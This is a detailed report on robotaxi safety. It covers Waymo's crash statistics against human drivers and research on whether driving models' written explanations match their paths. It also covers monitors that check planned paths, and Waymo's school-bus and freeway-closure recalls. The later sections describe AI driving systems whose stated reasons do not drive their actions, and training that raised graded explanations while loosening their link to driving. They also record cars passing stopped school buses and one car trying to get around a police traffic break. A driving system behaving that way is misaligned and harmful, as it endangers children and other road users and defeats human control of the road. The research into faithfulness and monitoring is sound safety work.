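The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two such studies. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in the same zip codes, and no bodily-injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, they had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

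Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against newer human-driven cars, which suggests that it doesn't come only from being compared with old cars. The result doesn't completely rule out that explanation, since Waymo's cars are newer still. Waymo took part in both studies, so they are less independent than the IIHS one.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in federal reports on Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe happened earlier, in a car with a safety operator. The absence of deaths is weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

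That rate is about twice the national one partly because it counts vehicles in crashes, whereas the national rate counts deaths. In Waymo's example of a similar mismatch, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash its cars are in, so the rate per vehicle is the fairer comparison. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and about 136 million death-free miles would be enough to match them.

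Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it includes deaths in the "serious injury or worse" category. That category had three crashes by June, so at most three were fatal, unless there are others among the cases marked "unknown".

There have been deaths since 2024. Police said a car hit a man in Dallas in August 2026 and sent him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). By that account, another vehicle started the crash, but the account doesn't settle whether the Waymo car could have avoided the second impact. Whether the automated car could have avoided the collision was also the difficult question about Cruise's first impact in San Francisco. Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's comparison,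 so the comparison would not include this death.

Other recent crashes with severe injuries began when someone drove into a stopped robotaxi. In Phoenix on 16 November, a speeding vehicle hit a Waymo car waiting at an intersection and pushed it into a second Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). One person had life-threatening injuries, reportedly the driver of the speeding vehicle. A similar crash in Scottsdale in June seriously injured the driver of an SUV.

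Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. Teoh and colleagues made their own assessment from the crash narratives, which Waymo itself had written. They judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to five of the 64 driverless crashes, and possibly to another five.

### Other companies

Nobody can do the same calculation for the other American operators. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that companies have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage figures, a company with few crashes may be safe or may have driven very little.

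Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, 41 of them with no human driver in the car. Teoh and colleagues thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of those 41, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, this difference could easily be due to chance. Jang also repeated the rear-end analysis without Waymo and got a similar result, about 14 crashes in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead for every 100 in which it was hit from behind. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 45, so this result is only a rough indication that the pattern extends beyond Waymo.

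Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the same period, none of them recorded as driverless. It has now driven enough miles for a rough comparison with human drivers. Zoox cites three million miles in support of its safety predictions, and human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about five airbag crashes over that distance. If Zoox published its crashes and miles by operating mode, readers could see whether its crash rate was much higher or much lower than the human rate.

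*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system, compared with 0.23 million for the benchmark. But according to the paper, such benchmarks usually represent average driving, including drunk drivers, rather than comparable cars or drivers. The Tesla figure also measures the software and its human supervisor together, so it can't be used to judge how a Tesla robotaxi performs with nobody ready to take over.

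Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide do most of their driving outside the United States. The federal reports don't cover it, so neither the IIHS study nor Jang's can be used to judge their safety.

### How well does the comparison hold up?

Human drivers don't report every crash, while robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing raw counts would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and it raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. But Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the correction, and the airbag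 comparison doesn't use it.

Waymo can match its driving to human driving by place but not by time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates tend to be higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This might mean that robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night. If so, the missing adjustment makes Waymo's record look worse than it should.

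The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but as Teoh and colleagues write, a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

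Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but about half of the driverless cars in police-reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. In the IIHS sample, 15 of the 33 crashes with an occupied Waymo car involved a known or possible injury, compared with 6 of the 31 with an empty one. If the empty cars had been occupied and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

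Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a minor part of the reduction. Having fewer people at risk of injury is also a benefit, although empty robotaxis could offset some of it by adding traffic.

Waymo changes its software all the time but pools miles from every version, because splitting them would leave fewer crashes to compare. This was a good reason when the fleet was small. But in the first half of 2026, the fleet drove about 15 million miles a month in Waymo's four oldest areas. Human drivers would have had more than 50 injury crashes over each month's distance, so Waymo could now publish a meaningful comparison for each quarter, and possibly for each major release. That would show much sooner whether an update had made the cars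 worse. Deaths are too rare to compare this way.

It is harder to extend these results to new places. The comparison covers five metropolitan areas, while Waymo operates in 14 cities and plans to enter snowy and foreign ones. It also leaves out freeways, where the company says it has too few miles for a separate result. Waymo's record on city streets would not have predicted the construction-zone failures that ended its freeway trips in November. Waymo says its release process, which also governed earlier expansions, should produce similar results elsewhere. That is plausible for ordinary streets in similar cities, but each new kind of road or weather needs its own evidence.

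Finally, Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. It publishes the data behind its comparison so that others can repeat the calculations, and federal regulators can punish a company that leaves out crashes. Cruise's first reports on its San Francisco crash show that a company can still omit the most important facts. Nearly all the published narratives in the IIHS study also had redactions, and some were blacked out completely. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces the Scottsdale crash report, which hides the day and the street names and puts Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona.

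Details missing from companies' crash narratives can affect research. Jang found that the AI model classified 20 of the 112 crashes with an airbag deployment in the structured data as too minor to report, because the narrative didn't mention the airbag. Of the 26 crashes in which the structured data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way from the narrative. Jang therefore used the structured data for the rear-end analysis.

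Dishonest reporting is unlikely to explain Waymo's results. To bring its true rate up to the human average, the company would have had to hide more than 800 injury crashes, each involving injured people and often police and insurers. It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate, probably well under half as many.

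### What a crash rate leaves out

A fleet can have a low average crash rate despite a rare but dangerous fault. If Waymo's fleet had had Cruise's post-crash fault, it would have caused about three serious crashes by June, even at the low end of Cruise's estimate, once every 100 million miles. That would have doubled Waymo's total from three to six, but its cars would still have had about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

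Crash rates don't include traffic violations that don't cause a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that they did so perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He argued that either the fault was new, so the earlier miles came from different software and were a poor guide to how the cars would behave around buses, or it was old, and Waymo had driven millions of miles without finding or fixing it.

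## Can anyone check what a learned driving system is trying to do?

Crash rates and scenario scores show what a car did, but not its system intent, meaning the goal and the interpretation of the scene that led the car to do it. How much an outsider can learn about that intent depends first on how the developer built the software.

### What each design leaves open to inspection

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software was modular. Each stage passed the next a description a person could read, such as a bicycle travelling along the left lane, so the log was good evidence of why the car didn't brake.

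An end-to-end model has no such handovers. Training adjusts the whole network together until its paths resemble those of human drivers, and its layers pass along long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. The main attraction is that engineers don't have to decide in advance what the planner needs to know about a cyclist. The drawback is that investigators can't simply look up how the network represented the cyclist after a crash.

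Vision-language-action models seem to offer a way to check what a driving system is trying to do, because they write down a reason before they choose a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in which a language model that also handles images takes in the camera pictures and the car's recent movement, then writes a short explanation. A second network uses the language model's internal record of the pictures and text to produce a path for roughly the next six seconds. One cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the explanation. A version without the explanation takes 29 milliseconds.

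Waymo's design, as the company described it in 2025, mixes these approaches, while Tesla and Wayve rely more on a single end-to-end model. Wayve has also built a research model, LINGO-2. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) groups it with Nvidia's because it can produce both commentary and a path. From these descriptions, an outsider can tell roughly how the software is arranged, but not whether a particular label or sentence determined a particular path.

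Nvidia has opened its models to much more outside testing. It published its training method and scores, and researchers can download the Alpamayo models and run their own experiments. Nvidia also used Alpamayo-R1 to drive a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention, though that falls far short of running a passenger service. The experiments on written reasoning below use Alpamayo or other research models, such as AutoVLA and ORION. The percentages from these experiments don't apply to Waymo's, Tesla's or Wayve's cars, although researchers could use the same methods on those cars if the companies allowed it.

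### Braking for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how a network can imitate good driving for the wrong reason. Two networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. The images for one show the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. For the other, the dashboard is covered. Both networks match the recorded driver closely. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians, but the other doesn't, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

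This problem is hard to spot in the recordings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds. The light is on in all but the first of those 30 frames. A network that brakes whenever the light is on therefore matches the driver in 97% of the braking frames and misses only the first, when the driver reacted to the pedestrian. On the road, no human presses the brake first, so the light stays off and the network never brakes.

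Researchers call this mistake causal confusion, in which a model treats something that accompanies an action as the action's cause. The car with the brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed the player's previous move as a small number in the corner of the screen. A network trained on these pictures predicted the player's moves in recordings not used for training better than one trained on the plain pictures, but it scored worse when it played the game.

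They also pointed to an earlier experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received a record of its own car's recent positions.

| Measure | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven, relative to the better network | 54% | 100% |
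| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information did better on the recordings but much worse when it was driving. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the other measures also show that it drove worse.

De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by intervening. If someone switches the brake light on while the road is clear, a human driver won't brake, which shows that the light doesn't cause braking. With ten candidate features, there are 2 to the 10th power, or 1,024, possible sets of true causes. The researchers trained one network that could run with any set of features switched off. They then found the right set by letting versions with different features switched off act, or by asking an expert about the situations where those versions disagreed most. This works well when engineers have a list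 of candidate features, but it is harder with a camera image, where a brake light is a few red pixels among millions.

Seven years later, the problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a standing hazard and describes two common forms in driving. In the copycat problem, a network that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action. In the inertia problem, a network that knows its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A robotaxi with the inertia problem might correctly stop behind a double-parked van and then never start moving again. So far, each form has needed either its own fix or an expensive general one, in which an expert is repeatedly asked what to do in the situations the network gets into.

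A high score on recorded drives can't rule out such shortcuts, because shortcuts help raise the score. Letting the software drive in a simulator is a better test, but it reveals a shortcut only in scenes where the shortcut and the true cause call for different actions.

### Does the car do what it writes?

If a car braked because its own indicator light was on, its written explanation might not mention the light, because the model has also learned to produce the explanation. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 on 700,000 video clips with written reasons attached. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote many of these reasons, using the two seconds before each decision to find causes and the following six seconds to establish what the driver did. This split sensibly kept later events out of the list of causes, but the reasons still describe what an onlooker would consider a good reason rather than what the driver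 was thinking.

Nvidia then tried to improve the explanations by rewarding the model for ones that another AI graded highly. In a small version of the model, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the explanations matched the model's driving less well, with the score for agreement between explanation and path falling from 0.62 to 0.53, and the paths themselves got slightly worse.

When Nvidia also rewarded agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the path, the agreement score rose to 0.85 and the paths improved. But training used simple rules to match the two. If the final score used similar rules, it may overstate agreement, because the model was trained to satisfy them.

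Yu and colleagues checked by hand 150 explanations from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because the pictures didn't support them. For example, a vehicle described as directly ahead was really in the next lane. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable explanations, so the explanation was both reliable and followed in about half of all cases. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the figure might be better in everyday driving. Explanations for keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those for changing lane were reliable in only 16 of 42.

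Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, got a much worse result. When Alpamayo 1.5's written plan was to move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. But they judged direction by where the path ended, which can mislead when the road curves. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the car's written plan was to nudge left round a rubbish bin, and it did so, but it finished 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading because the lane curved that way.

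Bends probably explain some of the 84 apparent contradictions, but they may not explain all of them, because AutoVLA ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from the same collection of drives. AutoVLA might have done better partly because more of its stated moves were full turns, which are easier to tell apart from a bend.

### Changing the explanation to see if the path changes

Even if the explanation matched the path perfectly, that wouldn't show that the explanation produced the path, because the model could derive both separately from the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some designs do this, partly because writing the explanation first is too slow for real-time driving.

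*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formally models driving as a chain from pictures to a description of the scene, then a justification, a manoeuvre and a path. An explanation is faithful if the path depends on this chain. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the pictures must not be able to restore the original plan by bypassing the chain. The paper proves that a faithful model's explanations will always be consistent with its paths, given a perfect judge of consistency. A consistent model isn't necessarily faithful, though, since it can work out its path some other way.

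Researchers therefore have to interfere with the model. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, ran such experiments in a driving simulator for *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's explanation with their own text, recomputed the internal record that the path decoder uses, and changed nothing else. As a control, they reinserted the model's own words by the same procedure, and the path didn't change at all.

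Alpamayo 1.5 adjusted its planned driving to match the text it was given. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept giving it the text about a car, it fell 20 metres behind its normal position in about six seconds.

Before any interference, ORION's stated speed changes matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. But when the researchers told ORION to accelerate, it braked. They then took one of its own explanations that made it slow down and shuffled the words into nonsense. The car planned to travel 0.43 metres less, almost the same as the 0.44 metres with the words in order. Repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. An auditor who checked only whether each model's statements matched its driving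 would have wrongly picked ORION as the more faithful one.

A driving model whose path follows its written explanations will also follow mistaken ones, and Yu and colleagues found mistakes in a third of the explanations. When Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. It always stopped for a car blocking its lane, whatever text it was given. Without the false text, it had stopped every time.

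These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real street. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so the simulator's artificial ones may have given it weaker evidence to weigh against the text. Manalu and colleagues used recorded drives instead. After subtracting the effect of harmless rewording, they found that reversing or replacing the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as much as blacking out the cameras did. They call the link between the stated decision and the path weak. However, blacking out the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the most effective edit moved the end of the path by about two metres, which could easily matter on a narrow street.

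Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect. When they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, its path stayed the same, but they tried this in only one scene. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that the text influences this model but clear visual evidence often outweighs it. The text may also affect speed more than steering, which would help explain why the model slowed down on command in the simulator but its steering often didn't seem to match its own "left" and "right".

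*Lost in Fog* (2026) suggests a more modest use for explanations, as warnings. Its experiments disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor input in nearly 16,000 cases. The path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. This doesn't show that the explanation caused the shift, because the disturbance could have caused both, but a sudden change of explanation could still be a useful warning.

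Developers can also try to train models to give faithful explanations. Foutter and colleagues built an AI critic that penalises inconsistencies between the images, the steps of the explanation and the path. By their measures, this made explanations 4% more faithful than the best existing training for agreement did, and made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare changes in a scene. But they also prove that consistency doesn't guarantee that the model used the explanation to choose the path.

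*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training explanations from a rule-based planner's record of the limits and safety checks that led to each path, so the explanations in the training data are true. The network that learns from them could still learn to explain paths and to choose them as two separate skills.

### Are the listed objects the ones that mattered?

Developers can also have a network list the objects it has detected. In a modular system, the planner works from that list, but in an end-to-end model the list may be a side output that doesn't influence the driving. The list then shows that the network can recognise a pedestrian, but not that the pedestrian affected the path.

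ORION's explanations include a list of objects, between a general description of the scene and a driving instruction. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, changing the object list and the instruction often made no difference to the text's effect on the path, while changing the general description did. That description typically mentioned things like clear weather and well-kept roads. When a pedestrian was standing or walking in the vehicle's lane, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, and included things that weren't there about 60% of the time.

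A more direct test is to remove an object from the pictures. Manalu and colleagues did this with more than 400 objects cited in three models' explanations of their driving, using software that also erased shadows and reflections. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, but the planned paths didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

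Chembu and colleagues tested whether models can identify which objects matter. They sorted the visible objects in each scene into those affecting the car now (perhaps a green light), those that could soon affect it (a pedestrian waiting at the kerb) and those that were irrelevant (a parked car). They then asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

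The best model answered 71% of the questions correctly, and guessing would have scored 46%. That model was a general-purpose one, and Alpamayo 1.5, which was built from it, scored 37%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so some of the drop may reflect poor formatting after training for another job. A model's score on the questions had almost no relation to the accuracy of its paths (correlation −0.1), and the model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. An examiner would therefore learn very little about how well these models drive by questioning them about the scene, or about what they understand by giving them a road test.

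### What a checker catches without the reason

A monitor that tests each planned path against collision rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, can catch a wrong reason behind the system's choices only after it leads to a path that breaks a rule.

Yu and colleagues measured how much it helps a checker to also read the explanation. They compared several checkers on the 100 cases with reliable explanations, nine of which had unsafe paths, and on 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous or unusual scenes. In the last two rows of the table, the judge is the AI model Claude Opus 5.5.

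| Checker | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe paths | Extra unsafe paths flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual camera pictures (better of two on the nine) | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Alarm for anyone within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Compares explanation with path | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Also uses a map of the lanes | 7 | 18 | 7 |

The checker did better when given the explanation. Being given the lane layout also helped, because the checker no longer mistook ordinary bends for swerves. The path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 cases where it contradicted a reliable explanation, and in 2 of the 74 where the two agreed. A contradiction is therefore a reasonable warning sign, although most contradictions were harmless.

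These results probably overstate how well the method would work on the road. People had already removed the unreliable explanations, which nobody could do in a moving car. The two checkers that ignored the explanation were also fairly crude, and a good collision monitor with accurate information about other road users might beat both. Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their explanations perfectly. In those cases the car did what it had written, which led to a hazard, so comparing the path with the explanation could not reveal the problem.

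### Is good behaviour enough?

Nobody can inspect a human driver's brain either. Governments license people after a short test and then judge them by their records. People also misremember or invent reasons for what they did, so a driver's account of a crash may be no more faithful than Alpamayo's. A reader replying to Koopman's article on Waymo's school bus failures made the related argument that nearly all human drivers break traffic rules many times a day, and that if robotaxis prevent many deaths, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations.

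This is a strong argument for situations that come up often. Waymo's fleet drives about 15 million miles a month, so if a type of junction comes up once every 100 miles, the fleet meets it about 150,000 times a month. A month without a failure at those junctions would show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in 50,000. How the software represented the junction would then hardly matter. The internal evidence is also currently too weak to outweigh such a record, since none of the experiments above shows that a model with more faithful explanations has fewer crashes.

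The argument is much weaker for rare situations. If something comes up once every million miles, the same fleet meets it 15 times a month. Even if the cars handle all 15 correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%. More driving would help, but only while the software stays the same. If the company released a major update every month, each version would collect only about 15 encounters. Engineers could count the earlier ones only if they had good reason to think the update hadn't changed how the car handles that situation, which is a claim about how the system works internally.

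An examiner can also assume that a human driver has basic knowledge that a learned system may lack. Someone who has never met a crossing guard still knows what a child is and why an adult might hold up a sign in the road. Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a guard's hand means something quite different from one on a post, and he expects end-to-end learning to have difficulty with rare cases like these. He doesn't claim that this caused Waymo's failures. A fleet's software can also repeat the same misunderstanding in thousands of cars, while a human driver's misunderstanding affects only one.

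If regulators are to judge driving systems by their behaviour, they would also have to be as strict with them as they are with people. Koopman thinks a person who had illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence.

Developers can combine the two kinds of evidence. Internal evidence is most useful at the moment for deciding which behaviour to test. If engineers suspect that a network brakes in response to its own indicator light, they can run the same scene with the light on and off, and then with and without the pedestrian. If they suspect that it mistakes a double-parked van for the end of a queue, they can add and remove the queue. An outside examiner with access to the company's simulator could repeat these paired tests after every update without seeing the code. The tests would reveal only the shortcuts that somebody had thought of, and only if the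 simulated images were realistic enough for the network to respond as it would on a real street.

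## Why do robotaxis misread school buses, police and closed roads, and how is a fix verified?

Most traffic rules apply to a particular place, so a robotaxi can look up many of them, such as speed limits and one-way streets, in its stored map. But people can suspend the ordinary rules for a few seconds or a few hours with a school bus's stop arm, a police officer's hand signal or a row of cones. The car then has to work out what that person wants, which vehicles the instruction applies to and when it ends.

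### Signals that suspend the ordinary rules

Drivers who stop for the stop sign on a school bus must stay stopped until the bus driver folds it away. A car that treats it like an ordinary stop sign will stop, then drive past while children may still be crossing. On many roads the sign also applies to oncoming traffic, and state laws differ on when a central divider exempts those drivers.

A driving system has to interpret traffic cones as a group, because a single cone that has blown onto the verge does not close a road or lane. The gap between two cones is often wide enough for a car, so a planner looking for free space can find a path through a closure.

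Police signals vary more. An officer may raise a palm to one lane only, and the order stands until the officer gives another signal, even if the traffic light turns green. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars weave across all the lanes to slow everyone behind them. The weaving is itself an order to stay behind, but software that predicts ordinary lane changes may try to pass.

A requirement such as "never pass a school bus while its stop arm is out" would need exceptions. An officer may wave traffic past a bus that has broken down with its arm extended, or an ambulance may come up behind a car that is waiting. Each exception needs a rule about which instruction takes priority. Waymo says errors in this kind of ranking contributed to its failures around school buses and freeway closures.

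Such errors are easy to miss in testing. A test that checks only whether a car stops for a school bus's stop arm would pass a car that sets off again too early.

### Atlanta and Austin, autumn 2025

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street on the bus's right. Children were getting off, the bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm and crossing control arm were out. The crossing control arm is a bar on the front bumper that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. The car stopped, then swung right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left in front of it and drove away down its left side.

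This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October. NHTSA had learned of the incident from the media. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

The stop arm is on a school bus's left side, so the bus probably hid it from the side street. That made the scene harder to interpret than one with a bus on a straight road, but the lights, crossing arm and children should have been enough even without the stop arm.

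Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and it deployed this release widely in mid-September. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path.

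So these cars had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop for it. The traffic violation resulted from a wrong forecast of what the bus was about to do, combined with a sensible rule against blocking buses. According to Waymo, the rule had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour. Engineers who tested the rule and the forecasts separately might have found nothing alarming in either.

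Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but Waymo's report doesn't name a city. In October, engineers found why cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The cars kept encountering school buses during the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update.

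Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall required no further work. Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions.

### Violations after the update

Using cameras on its buses, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by 20 November. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more incidents.

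The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children are travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November, when the update was complete. It also reported their complaint that five of the first 19 incidents happened after Waymo had told them the software was updated. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain the incidents after 17 November.

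By late January the count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January a car passed a bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Changing how the software weighs a stop arm against the risk of blocking a bus would not have corrected the agent's mistake.

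On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a news site's summary of the agency's document.

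That finding is hard to reconcile with the public counts. At least 14 of Austin's first 19 incidents came before Waymo told the district about the update, and the district had counted only four more by late January. Either NHTSA knows of many later, unpublicised incidents, or it left out some of the early ones.

The fix may still have helped. If the fleet met four times as many stopped buses after the update as before it, an update that prevented 70% of violations would still leave 1.2 times as many as before. NHTSA's finding that most violations came after the update therefore shows that the problem continued, but not whether the cars became less likely to pass a stopped bus.

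Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". A citation requires somebody to record the car and then issue a ticket. Austin's buses have cameras, but reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching, as Koopman points out. Schools also close for the summer. Even so, a spring and an autumn without citations in Austin would be real evidence of improvement there, and the more buses the cars met, the stronger that evidence would be.

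### Closed lanes and a traffic break, 2026

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. The dates up to June come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Later dates come from Rivers, who used the November recall documents, and from KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes ramp closure signs and enters planned freeway works in Phoenix |
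| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix; Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has changed its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
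| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 10 November | A car tries to get past a highway patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving takes effect |
| Later in November | Two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

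There were two freeway recalls, though press reports sometimes give 3,871 and sometimes 4,488 as if there were only one. The June recall covered fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. The November recalls also included the sixth generation.

In June, Waymo said its cars may have entered the construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both. Failing to recognise a closure calls for better perception. But if a car recognises the closure and treats something else, perhaps a slow vehicle ahead, as the greater danger, it needs to rank hazards differently. A test that checked only whether the car detected the cones would miss a ranking fault.

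The first version of Waymo's report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version of 2 July was more specific. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. The report contains no test results, so it doesn't show how well these changes worked.

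This fault was also much older than the school bus fault. The bus recall covers software released over eleven weeks, while the June freeway recall covers software going back to March 2022. For school buses, Waymo had to find out what a recent update had broken. On freeways, the cars may never have handled closures reliably, and the weakness probably became apparent only as they drove there more.

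Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, says Waymo returned to California and Arizona freeways in late July and early August, later than the 25 June date in Waymo's report. By either account, the remedy was in place well before the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

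During the traffic break, which involved no cones, two highway patrol cars were swerving between lanes to slow traffic when a Waymo car tried to pass them in the fast lane. An officer swerved to block the Waymo, and it tried to go around. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

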